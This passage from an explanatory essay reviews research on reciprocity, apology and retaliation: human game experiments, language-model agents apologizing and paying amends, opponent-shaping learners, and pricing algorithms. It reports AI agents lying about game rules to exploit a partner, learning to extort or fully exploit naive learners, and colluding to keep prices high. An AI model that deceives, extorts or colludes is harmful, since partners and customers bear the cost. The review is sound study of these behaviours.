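Boaz Keysar and colleagues studied this in *Reciprocity Is Not Give and Take* (2008) with the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to divide a sum of money. *The more you take the more you lose* (Medical Xpress, 2008) reports the figures from a version with 40 students and imaginary money. In one group, a partner with $100 gave each student $50. The students then received $100 to divide and gave back $49.50 on average. In the other group, each student had the $100 and the partner took $50 of it. These students also ended up with $50, but when it was their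 turn to take, they left the partner only $42. The same thing happened in downtown Chicago, where people played for $10 and kept the money.

People seem to respond to what an act means to them as well as to what it costs them. In Krakovsky's article *How Conflicts Escalate*, Keysar says that participants judged someone who gave them $50 to be more generous than someone who took $30 from them, although the taker left them with $70. The takers did not realize how greedy they looked. Someone who takes a bit more in return may therefore think the two are now even, while the other person sees a new and larger offense.

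Such a small difference can compound. Students who had $50 taken from them took $58 in return, or 1.16 times as much. If each later response grew by the same factor, the amounts would run 50, 58, 67, 78, 91, and the next player would take everything. This only illustrates the mechanism, since the experiments did not measure a constant factor. With a factor of exactly one, the retaliation would continue at the same level, like the alternating defections of two tit-for-tat players. With a factor below one, it would die out. Keysar also concludes that someone who wants to undo a harm has to give back more than they took.

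We can be less sure that taking grows from round to round than that people answer it harshly the first time. Keysar and colleagues found that it grew, but the results were mixed in *Culture and Patterns of Reciprocity* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2021), in which 232 pairs of students played the same game for four rounds. Singaporean pairs took more and more from each other, while American pairs took about the same amount throughout. In a second study of eight rounds, pairs in Hong Kong escalated slightly, at the edge of statistical significance, and American pairs again did not. When the game was about giving, the American pairs in both studies became more generous over time. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to culture, particularly how much people attend to possible losses. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why Americans escalated in Chicago and not in the later studies.

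### What an apology can prove

An offender can apologize to end a quarrel, but the victim has to decide whether to believe the apology. Suppose one player's betrayal has led both players to defect in a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The offender apologizes, and the victim will cooperate if the apology is convincing.

If the victim believes an apology and cooperates again, both sincere and insincere offenders benefit. An offender who means to defect again gets 5 in the next round instead of 1, a gain of 4, and after that the victim stops cooperating for good. An offender who means to cooperate from now on gets 3 instead of 1 in every round, a total gain of 2/(1 − δ), or 8 points when δ = 0.75. If apologizing doesn't reduce the offender's payoff (economists call such messages cheap talk), both kinds of offender will apologize, and the victim can't tell from an apology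 which kind made it.

Now suppose the victim accepts an apology only if the offender first pays compensation of k points. Paying is worthwhile for the offender who means to cooperate, and not for the one who means to defect again, when

T − P < k < (R − P)/(1 − δ).

With these numbers, k has to be between 4 and 8. A smaller payment would still leave the dishonest offender with a profit, and a larger one would cost the honest offender more than renewed cooperation is worth. Such a payment exists only if δ is greater than (T − R)/(T − P) = 1/2, which is also the threshold for grim trigger. So if the expected future is too short for the threat of lasting defection to keep a selfish player cooperating, it is also too short for a payment to show that an offender's intentions are good.

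Compensation can also help even if it proves nothing about the betrayer's intentions. A victim who cooperates while the other player defects gets 0 points instead of the 1 point they would get by defecting too, so a one-point payment covers the loss from wrongly trusting the other player once.

### Words and amends between people

Bottom and colleagues compared apologies with and without amends. In their study, 225 students at Washington University in St. Louis played against a program they believed was another person. Points raised their chance of winning $10. If both players cooperated, each got 3.6 points, and if both defected, each got 0.03. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 0.

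After 5 or 15 rounds, the program defected twice. It then sent a message that either admitted the act ("I was just trying to do a little better for myself") or blamed the experimenter for taking the wrong card. It defected for four more rounds so that cooperation would die out, then apologized and suggested starting again. One group of students received only these words. The program offered a second group one round in which it would cooperate while the student defected, and offered a third group two such rounds. It asked a fourth group, "What will it take for you to cooperate again?"

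Words alone helped somewhat, and the offers of amends helped significantly more. The main measure was cooperation in the last five rounds. By then the students knew when the game would end, so they had little selfish reason to pretend. After a short history of cooperation, admitting the breach also worked better than denying it. The open question did not work as planned, because many students did not answer it or asked for nothing. Bottom and colleagues suspected that the question made the victim responsible for fixing the problem, so they recruited 40 more students and changed the wording to "What can I do to get you to cooperate again?"

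The signalling argument doesn't fully explain why the amends worked. By the time of the offer, both sides were defecting and earning 0.03 a round. If the offender then cooperated while the student defected, the student's payoff rose to 4 and the offender's fell only from 0.03 to 0. An offender who planned another betrayal could easily have accepted that loss, so the offer should have been little better than words as evidence of good intentions. Perhaps the students were responding to the gain, or to the offender's willingness to accept a worse outcome than theirs. A contrite tit-for-tat player shows the same willingness without any message, by accepting retaliation.

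Later evidence suggests that compensation works as a gesture. *Understanding the Effects of Substantive Responses on Trust Following a Transgression* (2011) found that penance restored trust to the extent that people took it as a sign of repentance. Bottom and colleagues describe a feud in Montenegro that fits this finding. One clan offered another a large store of weapons to end the feud, and the leader of the wronged clan took only the gun that had killed his brother.

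Whether an apology works better than a denial also depends on what the offender has apparently done wrong. *Promises and Lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) describes an experiment in which people watched a job candidate respond to an accusation that she had filed an incorrect tax return in her previous job. When she was accused of incompetence, viewers trusted her more if she apologized than if she denied it, but when she was accused of dishonesty, they trusted her more if she denied it. This seems to conflict with the finding that admitting a selfish act worked better than denying it. One difference is that the students in the game had seen the defection themselves, whereas the viewers could not tell whether the accusation was true.

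Schweitzer and colleagues were surprised to find that an apology was not enough in their experiment. Lount and colleagues point out that the breach in that study came at the start of the relationship, while the studies in which apologies worked had let some cooperation develop first. If timing is the reason, apologies work least well after early breaches, which do the most damage. No experiment described here varied both the apology and the timing of the breach, with the opening round as one of the times.

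### Apologies between language models

Language models apologize readily, so what an apology proves matters in practice when they act as agents. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested four models between August and October 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral Large 3. Each model played against a copy of itself.

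The researchers told the agents the outcome of a round they had not played: mutual cooperation, mutual defection, or a one-sided defection by either agent. Each agent then decided whether to apologize, wrote a message of up to 30 words, and chose a reason such as remorse or repairing trust. After both agents saw these decisions, each chose its next move in a separate prompt. Payoffs were penalties, so lower numbers were better. A one-sided defection always gave the defector 0 and the victim 10, while the other penalties came in three versions.

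| Version | Both cooperate | Both defect |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2 each | 6 each |
| Mild | 2 each | 8 each |
| Harsh | 5 each | 8 each |

A full set had 480 records, covering four models, four prior outcomes, three versions and ten repetitions. The researchers collected one set in which agents knew only the last outcome, and another in which an apologizing agent could also pay compensation. In a further 7,680 records, agents were given one more round of history, including who had apologized in it, which brought the total to 8,640.

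GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologized almost every time they had defected and rarely otherwise. Mistral also apologized when it was the victim. In the 30 such records without history or compensation, both agents apologized every time and then both defected. Claude's apologies depended on earlier ones. After defecting while the other agent cooperated, Claude apologized about 70% of the time if both agents had apologized in the previous round, but only 23% of the time if only Claude had.

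The next table shows what happened after an agent defected against a cooperator and apologized. "Offender" means the agent that defected. The second column comes from the records in which payment was impossible, and the other columns from those in which it was possible.

| Model | Cooperated next after words alone (offender / victim) | Apologies with payment | Average payment | Cooperated next after payment (offender / victim) | Both cooperated after payment |
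|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% / 66% | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 100% / 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% / 46% | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 100% / 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% / 76% | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 36% / 43% | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% / 21% | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 60% / 3% | 3% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini offenders who apologized usually cooperated on their next move, even when they didn't pay compensation. Their victims cooperated less often. Gemini provides the most useful comparison because its offenders sometimes paid and sometimes did not, and they cooperated next in all 30 records. The victims cooperated in all 8 cases with payment but in only 4 of the 22 without. This large gap is what we would expect if payment persuades victims, but the agents chose whether to pay, and the penalty version may have influenced both the offender's offer and the victim's reply. GPT-5.5 offers no such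 comparison because it left out the payment only once.

Claude showed the opposite pattern, with both agents cooperating in 3 of the 14 cases with payment and 9 of the 16 without. Mistral always paid, including after mutual defection, when none of the other models did. Paying seldom helped, because Mistral agents that had just suffered a one-sided defection defected in 59 of 60 cases in the compensation experiment.

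Confusion about the options may have caused part of the trouble. The prompts called defection Option A and cooperation Option B, and Claude and Mistral sometimes recommended Option A as the cooperative choice. In one record, Claude proposed that both agents play Option A to avoid losses and transferred two penalty points. Both then defected. A reader who saw only the moves would call this a broken promise, although the agent had done what it proposed. Ufeoshi and colleagues say that their data cannot show whether such cases reflect persuasion, a misreading of the payoffs, or a mismatch between writing a message and choosing a move.

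Agents' stated reasons also did not reliably predict whether both agents would cooperate next. In the records with history, agents often said after a one-sided defection that they wanted to repair trust. When they gave that reason, both agents cooperated next about 74% of the time with Claude and 23% with Mistral.

The payments were also too small to prove good intentions by the earlier standard. An offender who planned to defect again, and whose victim would otherwise defect too, could reduce its next penalty from 6 or 8 points to 0 if the payment persuaded the victim to cooperate. Only a payment larger than that reduction would rule out the plan, and the averages were between 3.5 and 5.0. Gemini's average of 5 splits the victim's penalty evenly, which looks more like fairness than an attempt to prove good intentions. The payments were only nominal in any case, because the adjusted penalties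 shown to the agents did not count toward any later total and the experiment ended with the next move.

For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether restored cooperation would have lasted. (A later section describes truces between coding agents that share a computer.) The agents were also apologizing for defections that the researchers had assigned to them, and they may treat defections they choose themselves differently. Each model played only against a copy of itself, so the results don't show whether a Mistral victim would have accepted GPT-5.5's payment or a GPT-5.5 victim would have forgiven Mistral.

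## Learning agents that anticipate retaliation

Unlike the language models that apologized to each other, some artificial agents learn as they play. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different moves, observes the payoffs, and becomes more likely to repeat the moves that did well. Its strategy, which researchers call a policy, keeps changing, and so does its partner's. A defection can therefore provoke retaliation in the next round and also change what the partner learns to do in every later game.

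### Why two simple learners end up defecting

A naive learner, the simplest kind, adjusts its policy as if its partner's policy would stay the same. Suppose Ann and Ben are naive learners playing the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. At first each cooperates half the time, whatever happened in the previous round. Cooperating then earns Ann 1.5 per round on average, and defecting earns her 3. She loses nothing later by defecting, because Ben's next move does not depend on hers. She therefore learns to defect more often, and Ben does the same. Once he cooperates only 10% of the time, she averages 0.3 by cooperating and 1.4 by defecting, so she learns to defect even more often.

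Ann would benefit from cooperating if Ben cooperated more often after she cooperated than after she defected. But Ben has no reason to learn to respond this way, because Ann's moves don't depend on his either. As a result, neither agent learns to retaliate, though each would respond to retaliation if the other used it.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained 50 pairs of naive learners with memory-one strategies. Mutual cooperation gave each learner −1 per round and mutual defection −2, and the pairs ended up averaging −1.98. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, gave naive learners a more favorable start by beginning each game as if both had just cooperated. Games lasted 20 rounds on average. Cooperation still became reliable only when the payoff for defecting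 against a cooperator was too low for the game to be a dilemma. In laboratory experiments, people have learned to cooperate under comparable conditions.

Cooperation also emerges more easily in simulated evolution than among learning agents. A mutation can produce a complete tit-for-tat player that risks one bad round with each defector but gains a great deal when it meets another tit-for-tat player. A learning agent changes its policy in small steps, and a slight tendency to retaliate brings no such gain.

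Language models start out more cooperative, but the same kind of training removes the difference. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to maximize their own payoffs against copies of themselves. The prompts called the two moves A and B to keep the models from recognizing the prisoner's dilemma. All the models at first earned more than the payoff for mutual defection, but their earnings fell to that level during training. The tendency toward defection is strong but has exceptions, since some equally simple pricing algorithms have learned to punish a price cut.

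### Building retaliation in

One remedy is to program the response rather than rely on training to produce it. This is easy in a prisoner's dilemma, where a tit-for-tat player only has to copy its partner's last move. In most situations, however, defecting is not a single action. In the game Coins, for example, a red player and a blue player move around a five-by-five grid on which red and blue coins appear. Picking up any coin earns a player 1 point, but taking a coin of the partner's color makes the partner lose 2. Their combined score is highest if each takes only its own color, though each has an incentive to take every coin. A step to the left could be part of either strategy, so that move alone doesn't show whether a player is cooperating.

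Lerer and Peysakhovich designed a version of tit-for-tat for such games, which they call approximate Markov tit-for-tat. It works in four steps.

1. Before the game, the designers train two policies by letting copies of the agent play each other. For the cooperative policy, each copy's reward is the sum of both players' points. For the selfish policy, it is the copy's own points.
2. During the game, the agent follows the cooperative policy and watches the partner. If the partner makes a different move from the one the cooperative policy recommends, the agent simulates the game many times from each of the two moves, with both players cooperating afterwards. The difference in the partner's average total is an estimate of what the partner gained by deviating.
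3. The agent adds up these gains. When the sum passes a threshold, it calculates how many rounds of selfish play would make the partner lose more than it gained, by a set margin, and plays selfishly for that long.
4. The agent then clears the record and returns to cooperation, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner who defects once gains 2 points, then loses 2 points in each round of mutual defection that follows, multiplied by δ for every round of delay. At δ = 0.9, the partner loses 1.8 over one round and 3.42 over two, so two rounds are enough to outweigh the gain. At δ = 0.6, the partner loses only 1.92 over two rounds, so the agent needs three. Plain tit-for-tat could not deter a selfish partner at δ = 0.6, but a retaliation that has an adjustable length and always ends can. By Lerer and Peysakhovich's condition, it works for any δ above 1/2,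 which is also the threshold for grim trigger, where retaliation is permanent.

The next table gives average scores in Coins. The "grim" agent permanently switches to the selfish policy as soon as its partner departs from the recommended move.

| Agent | Score with a copy of itself | Score against a selfish partner | Partner's score if it cooperates | Partner's score if it is selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
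| Always cooperative | 68 | −56 | 68 | 109 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 2 | −56 | 2 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | 63 | −14 | 65 | 32 |
| Grim | 2 | 2 | −56 | 3 |

The partner earns more by cooperating only when the agent plays approximate Markov tit-for-tat. This agent still loses something to a selfish partner, who can exploit it each time it returns to cooperation. A grim agent does no better than a constantly selfish one because two cooperative players often take different routes to the same coin, and the grim agent treats any difference as a betrayal. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat avoids this problem by measuring the partner's gain, since a harmless detour gains the partner nothing.

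Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained a naive learner against each of the first three agents, whose policies stayed fixed. It learned to take every coin from the cooperative agent but to cooperate with the one that retaliated. So naive learners can learn to cooperate with a partner that already retaliates, but two naive learners trained together fail to cooperate because neither retaliates.

To use this method, designers must be able to simulate the game, know the partner's payoffs, and decide in advance what counts as cooperation, which here means maximizing the two players' combined score. A partner with a different idea of a fair division could face retaliation for moves it considered cooperative.

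### Learning to change what the partner learns

In the second remedy, opponent shaping, an agent still learns its response through training, but it also considers how its own policy will affect what its partner learns. Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea in "Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness", which gave their method its name, LOLA.

Let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be player 1's expected total when the two players use policies θ₁ and θ₂. With memory-one strategies, each θ stands for five probabilities of cooperating. A naive learner changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁ fastest while θ₂ stays fixed. A LOLA learner tries to raise

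V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂.

Δθ₂ is the step that player 2 would take next as a naive learner, and η is the size of that step. It depends on θ₁, because player 1's policy determines which changes would benefit player 2. For small steps, the LOLA learner moves in the direction

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η (∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first term is the one a naive learner uses. In the second term, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much player 1 would gain if player 2 changed its policy, and the last factor measures how much player 1 can alter player 2's incentive to make that change.

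To see why this leads toward tit-for-tat, suppose Ben still cooperates at random half the time. Ann cooperates with probability p after he has cooperated and q after he has defected, where p + q = 1. If Ben cooperates once instead of defecting, he loses 1.5 points on average in that round. In the next round, Ann is more likely to cooperate by p − q, and her cooperation is worth 3.5 points to him on average (3 if he cooperates and 4 if he defects). His total therefore changes by

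−1.5 + 3.5δ(p − q).

When p and q are equal, Ben learns to defect. At δ = 0.9, he starts learning to cooperate once p exceeds q by about 0.48. Ann gains if Ben cooperates more, so the second term in the LOLA formula raises p and lowers q. Naive learning would lower both, because Ann scores fewer points in the current round by cooperating and Ben's next move doesn't depend on hers.

Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA learners with exact knowledge of the payoffs and each other's policies played in line with tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for pairs of naive learners. The table shows the average payoffs per round when different learners played each other. A second-order learner assumes its partner uses LOLA.

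| Pair | First learner | Second learner |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA and second-order | −1.14 | −1.17 |

A naive learner would do better by switching to LOLA, whatever learning method its partner uses. A LOLA learner whose partner also uses LOLA gains nothing by looking one step further ahead.

LOLA is harder to use outside such small games. A LOLA learner needs its partner's policy and payoffs, or estimates of them. In a version of Coins, LOLA learners that could see each other's policies took coins of their own color about 80% of the time, compared with only about 60% for those that had to infer the policies. LOLA learners also assume that their partner is naive, which is false when the partner is another LOLA learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this arrogant, because each tries to shape the other's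 learning without allowing for the other's attempt to do the same.

### Shaping can become extortion

When a LOLA learner met a naive one, both did better than two naive learners, but the LOLA learner gained more. An agent that can influence what its partner learns has no selfish reason to accept equal shares, because it would do best if the partner learned to always cooperate even though the agent often defected.

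In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed how far this can go even with a fixed memory-one strategy. A player using one of their extortion strategies can ensure that, over a long game,

own average − P = χ × (partner's average − P),

whatever the partner does. P is the payoff for mutual defection, and χ is a number above 1 that the extortioner chooses. With χ = 3, the extortioner's surplus over P is three times the partner's. The table constructs such a strategy for the usual payoffs, where P = 1.

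| Last round (own move first) | Own surplus | Partner's surplus | Own − 3 × partner's | Probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 0.85 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 0.50 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 0.27 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each probability equals the extortioner's last move (1 for cooperation, 0 for defection) plus 1/26 of the number in the fourth column. If those numbers were positive on average, the extortioner's rate of cooperation would keep rising, and if they were negative, it would keep falling. The rate has to stay between 0 and 1, so over a long game the numbers must average zero, which means that the extortioner's surplus is three times the partner's.

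A partner who always defects against the extortioner gets 1 point per round. A partner who always cooperates gets 1.91, while the extortioner gets 3.73, more than the 3 it could earn from steady mutual cooperation. The partner's best response is to cooperate every time and accept the smaller share. A naive learner will tend to learn this, because cooperating more always raises its payoff. Two extortioners get only 1 point each, because each one's surplus above 1 point has to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero.

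People often refuse to give in to extortion. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports an experiment in which participants played against either an extortioner or a generous player. The extortioners outscored every human opponent but earned less than the generous players did. Participants withheld some cooperation from the extortioners, which lowered their own earnings but lowered the extortioners' more. With χ = 3, a partner who gives up 0.2 points per round lowers the extortioner's payoff by 0.6. A payoff-maximizing learner has no reason to punish a fixed extortioner this way, because doing so lowers its own payoff.

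Later experiments show when resistance to extortion fails. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, partners again defected often against human extortioners, although they would have earned more by cooperating fully. The extortioners earned less than generous players unless they received a €10 bonus, but the defections did not make them more cooperative. Extortion did pay in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, in a treatment that gave one player the power to have others replaced. Extortioners with that power earned 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1, while players who had the power but did not extort earned 22.1. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) also reported that extortion can outperform generosity. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation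 payoff*, found that attempts at extortion succeeded only where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, and otherwise led cooperation to break down. Whether people resist extortion therefore seems to depend on whether they have a reasonable alternative to giving in.

### How two extortioners can learn to cooperate

Shaping can lead to extortion, yet two LOLA learners cooperate. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. Their "learning-aware" agent observed a series of games while its naive partner updated its policy between them. The agent adjusted its policy to raise its total payoff over the whole series, so it could learn that a sacrifice in one game improved the partner's behavior in the next. Unlike a LOLA learner, it didn't need to know the partner's policy or method of learning.

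Agents that anticipate retaliation learned to extort naive learners, even when they started out always defecting. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, they learned to cooperate. Extortion makes cooperating more profitable for the other player, so each agent cooperated more in response to the other. Extortioners that are still learning can therefore escape the mutual defection that two fixed extortioners would be stuck in.

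Mixed groups of naive and learning-aware agents reached cooperation, but groups of only learning-aware agents stayed at mutual defection. Learning-aware agents update only after a whole series of games, so within a series none of them can see how its behavior affects what the others learn. In a mixed group, a learning-aware agent learns to reward cooperation by playing against naive learners, and playing against other learning-aware agents moves it from extorting its opponents toward equal terms.

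Meulemans and colleagues used the same idea to explain LOLA. A LOLA learner simulates a naive partner, but starts the simulation from the real partner's current policy. If it looks only a few steps ahead, the simulated partner still behaves much like the real one, which is also a shaper, and the two real agents learn to cooperate. If it looks many steps ahead, the simulated partner turns into an ordinary naive learner. Both agents then learn to extort a naive learner, though neither is facing one, and both get low payoffs. When Meulemans and colleagues trained a new naive learner against one of these policies, learned with a 20-step lookahead, the naive learner submitted to extortion.

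The learning-aware agents also cooperated in a more complex game. Two players collect apples, which grow faster when someone stops collecting to clean a nearby river, and either player can temporarily freeze the other. When paired with each other, the learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more evenly and froze each other less often than agents using earlier methods did. When they were paired with naive agents, the naive agents did more of the cleaning.

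A similar process can occur without a special shaping method. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks on prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Half the games were against another learner and half against a memory-one strategy with randomly chosen probabilities. The agents weren't told which kind of partner they had, so they had to work out its strategy and adapt within each game. Their underlying policies changed only between games.

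Weis and colleagues then studied the process one step at a time. They froze an agent that had learned to adapt to random strategies and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, because a partner that quickly finds the best response will give in to an extortioner within the game. When two such extortioners trained against each other, they moved toward cooperation. In the full version of the experiment, agents learned to cooperate without separate training stages. They ended in mutual defection if they trained only against another learner, or if they could see from the start what kind of partner they had.

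This suggests that training with varied partners may be enough for agents to learn to cooperate, which would matter for language models because they also adapt within a conversation. The evidence so far comes from small networks playing one game. If this explanation is right, agents learn to cooperate because each is open to extortion, so the same training could leave them exposed to a partner that has learned only to exploit.

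### Tying the partner's gains to one's own

Advantage Alignment is a simpler shaping method, which Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. In reinforcement learning, the advantage of a move is how much better the player can expect to do after it than it would on average from the same position. Ordinary training makes moves with a positive advantage more likely. Duque and colleagues replace the agent's advantage in round t, A₁(t), with

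A₁*(t) = A₁(t) + βδ × [Σₖ₌₀ᵗ⁻¹ δᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)] × A₂(t).

The term in brackets sums the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting most, and A₂(t) is the partner's advantage in the current round. The agent multiplies these two quantities, scales the product by β, and adds the result to its usual advantage. The effect depends on the signs of the two quantities.

| The agent's earlier rounds went | If its move is good for the partner | If its move is bad for the partner |
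|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | The move becomes more likely | The move becomes less likely |
| Worse than expected | The move becomes less likely | The move becomes more likely |

The agent uses the product because a partner tends to choose moves that lead to higher payoffs. If the agent benefits a partner that cooperated earlier, cooperating becomes more valuable to the partner, and it will cooperate more often. Benefiting a partner that defected would encourage more defection. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way played much like tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues also proved that LOLA uses a similar product of advantages, and that their extra term is zero at any Nash equilibrium. Because the term is zero there, the method won't disturb a cooperative equilibrium, but it also won't push a pair that already always defects toward cooperation.

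Piche and colleagues, a team that includes several of the same researchers, applied Advantage Alignment to Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with seven billion parameters. In each round of one of their games, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each player has a private rock, paper or scissors hand, and each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages about their hands, then say at the same time how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they share the coins in proportion to their requests. They earn most over time by being honest and letting whoever values the coins more take them all.

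The table shows average points per round. "Greedy" models trained to maximize their own points, and "cooperative" ones to maximize both players' points.

| Pair | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative and cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, both | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
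| Advantage Alignment and cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Models trained with Advantage Alignment gained less than they would have from full cooperation, but were protected against greedy partners. In one game, the model answered a greedy request with one of its own, then cooperated again after the partner did. It also took somewhat more than its share from partners who never retaliated. Instructing an untrained model to play in a tit-for-tat style worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the games about dividing items, where it is less clear what counts as a defection.

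Piche and colleagues then tested whether a new learner could exploit these models while their policies stayed fixed. Against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort, the learner's points rose steadily and its partner's fell. The learner sometimes lied about the rules, for example by saying that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted the claim and asked for fewer coins. Against a model trained with Advantage Alignment, the learner found no way to exploit its partner and learned to cooperate, as the naive learner in Coins had done with a retaliating partner.

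The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with a different model, Olmo3 7B, failed. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) left Advantage Alignment out of a tournament because it failed their checks against the original results. Training also requires knowing how well the partner is doing, although the trained agent can play without it.

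With more than two players, it is less clear whom to retaliate against. In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) applied the method to simulated companies and investors facing climate risk. The extra term multiplied the sum of the agent's own past advantages by the current advantage of every other player. Their agents achieved higher total wealth than agents trained with the other methods compared. But the sum of past advantages doesn't identify which player helped or hurt the agent. So if one company's behavior hurts an agent, the extra term also discourages moves that help the other players. This resembles crosstalk, in which one partner's defection reduces cooperation with another.

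### One language model exploiting another

GPT-OSS-120B did not learn during its games, so the learner only had to find a fixed weakness. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether a language model can also exploit a partner that keeps learning. Two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, played prisoner's dilemmas of 20 rounds. The naive copy saw only the result of the previous round and updated after each game. The shaper also saw how often each outcome had occurred over a series of five games, and updated only at the end of the series, to raise its total payoff.

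Two copies of the naive learner ended up defecting against each other, earning 1.00 point per round each. When one of the two was a shaper instead, it averaged 3.96 points per round and its partner 0.10. The shaper cooperated often at first, cut back sharply, and then held steady for a while to keep its partner cooperating. It then slowly withdrew most of its remaining cooperation. The shaper had to encourage partners for longer if they started out less cooperative, but it exploited them almost as fully. An ordinary learner given a summary of earlier rounds did not achieve the same result, so the extra information alone does not explain the shaper's advantage.

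This is worse for the partner than the extortion that Press and Dyson described, under which the partner would never average less than the payoff for mutual defection. The naive model could have raised its payoff from 0.10 to at least 1 by defecting, and it is unclear why it didn't learn to do so. Possibly it had become so consistently cooperative that it almost never tried defecting, and so had little chance to learn that defecting would raise its payoff.

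Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome. All pairs then learned to cooperate, and the partner earned 2.86 per round. Whether shaping led to exploitation or cooperation therefore depended on the shaper's payoffs. These results come from one small model that could choose between only two moves. They apply most directly to systems that continue training on their own interactions, because a partner could use those interactions to influence them.

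A shaper can also treat partners differently. Lee and colleagues trained a neural network to decide how an agent should change its policy after each match of 20 rounds, using only the agent's own experience. After 50 matches between the agent and a naive learner, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and the agent in 16.4%. To check that shaping was responsible, they repeated the matches but froze the agent's policy after the first one. The naive learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so the agent's changes in behavior over time had drawn out the cooperation. Against a copy of itself, the same agent cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds.

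This cooperation between copies came partly from the training setup, not from self-interest alone. When the agent played a copy of itself, Lee and colleagues credited both with the average of their two payoffs. Exploiting a copy therefore brought no reward during training, whereas exploiting a naive learner did.

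## Pricing algorithms that punish a price cut

Cooperation between competing sellers hurts their customers, whereas in most of the games so far it helped the players and hurt nobody else. A seller cooperates with its rival by keeping its price high, and defects by cutting it. If the rival retaliates with a cut of its own, a price war follows, which is bad for both sellers and good for their customers. Economists call it collusion when sellers keep prices high because each expects retaliation for a cut. The collusion is tacit if the sellers never agreed to it.

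Most research on pricing algorithms uses the same simulated market, in which two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to supply. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the share of customers who buy from seller 1 is

q₁ = exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1],

where the 1 stands for buying nothing. The table applies this formula to 100 potential customers.

| Prices | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit | Customers who buy |
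|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.92 | 34 | 34 | 73 |
| Seller 1 cuts to 1.66, seller 2 stays at 1.92 | 41 | 20 | 84 |
| Both charge 1.47 | 22 | 22 | 94 |

At the competitive price, 1.47, neither seller can gain by changing its price alone. A single owner of both firms would charge 1.92, the monopoly price. The profits are in the same order as the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, and the threat of returning to 1.47 forever can sustain the monopoly price when δ is above about 0.4. Moving from the competitive to the monopoly price raises the sellers' joint profit by 23 but costs customers about 39, counting both the higher price and the purchases they give up.

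### Two algorithms learn to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two Q-learning algorithms in this market. A Q-learner keeps a table of how much profit it expects from each action in each situation. Here the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices per seller there were 225 situations, and so 3,375 entries. After each period the algorithm updated one entry:

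new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + δ × best entry in the next situation).

In the main experiment, α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95. The algorithms began by choosing prices at random, then gradually shifted to choosing whichever price had the highest entry. Nobody told them to collude, and they could not communicate. With typical settings, a pair needed 850,000 periods to settle, which would take years even if each period lasted a few minutes.

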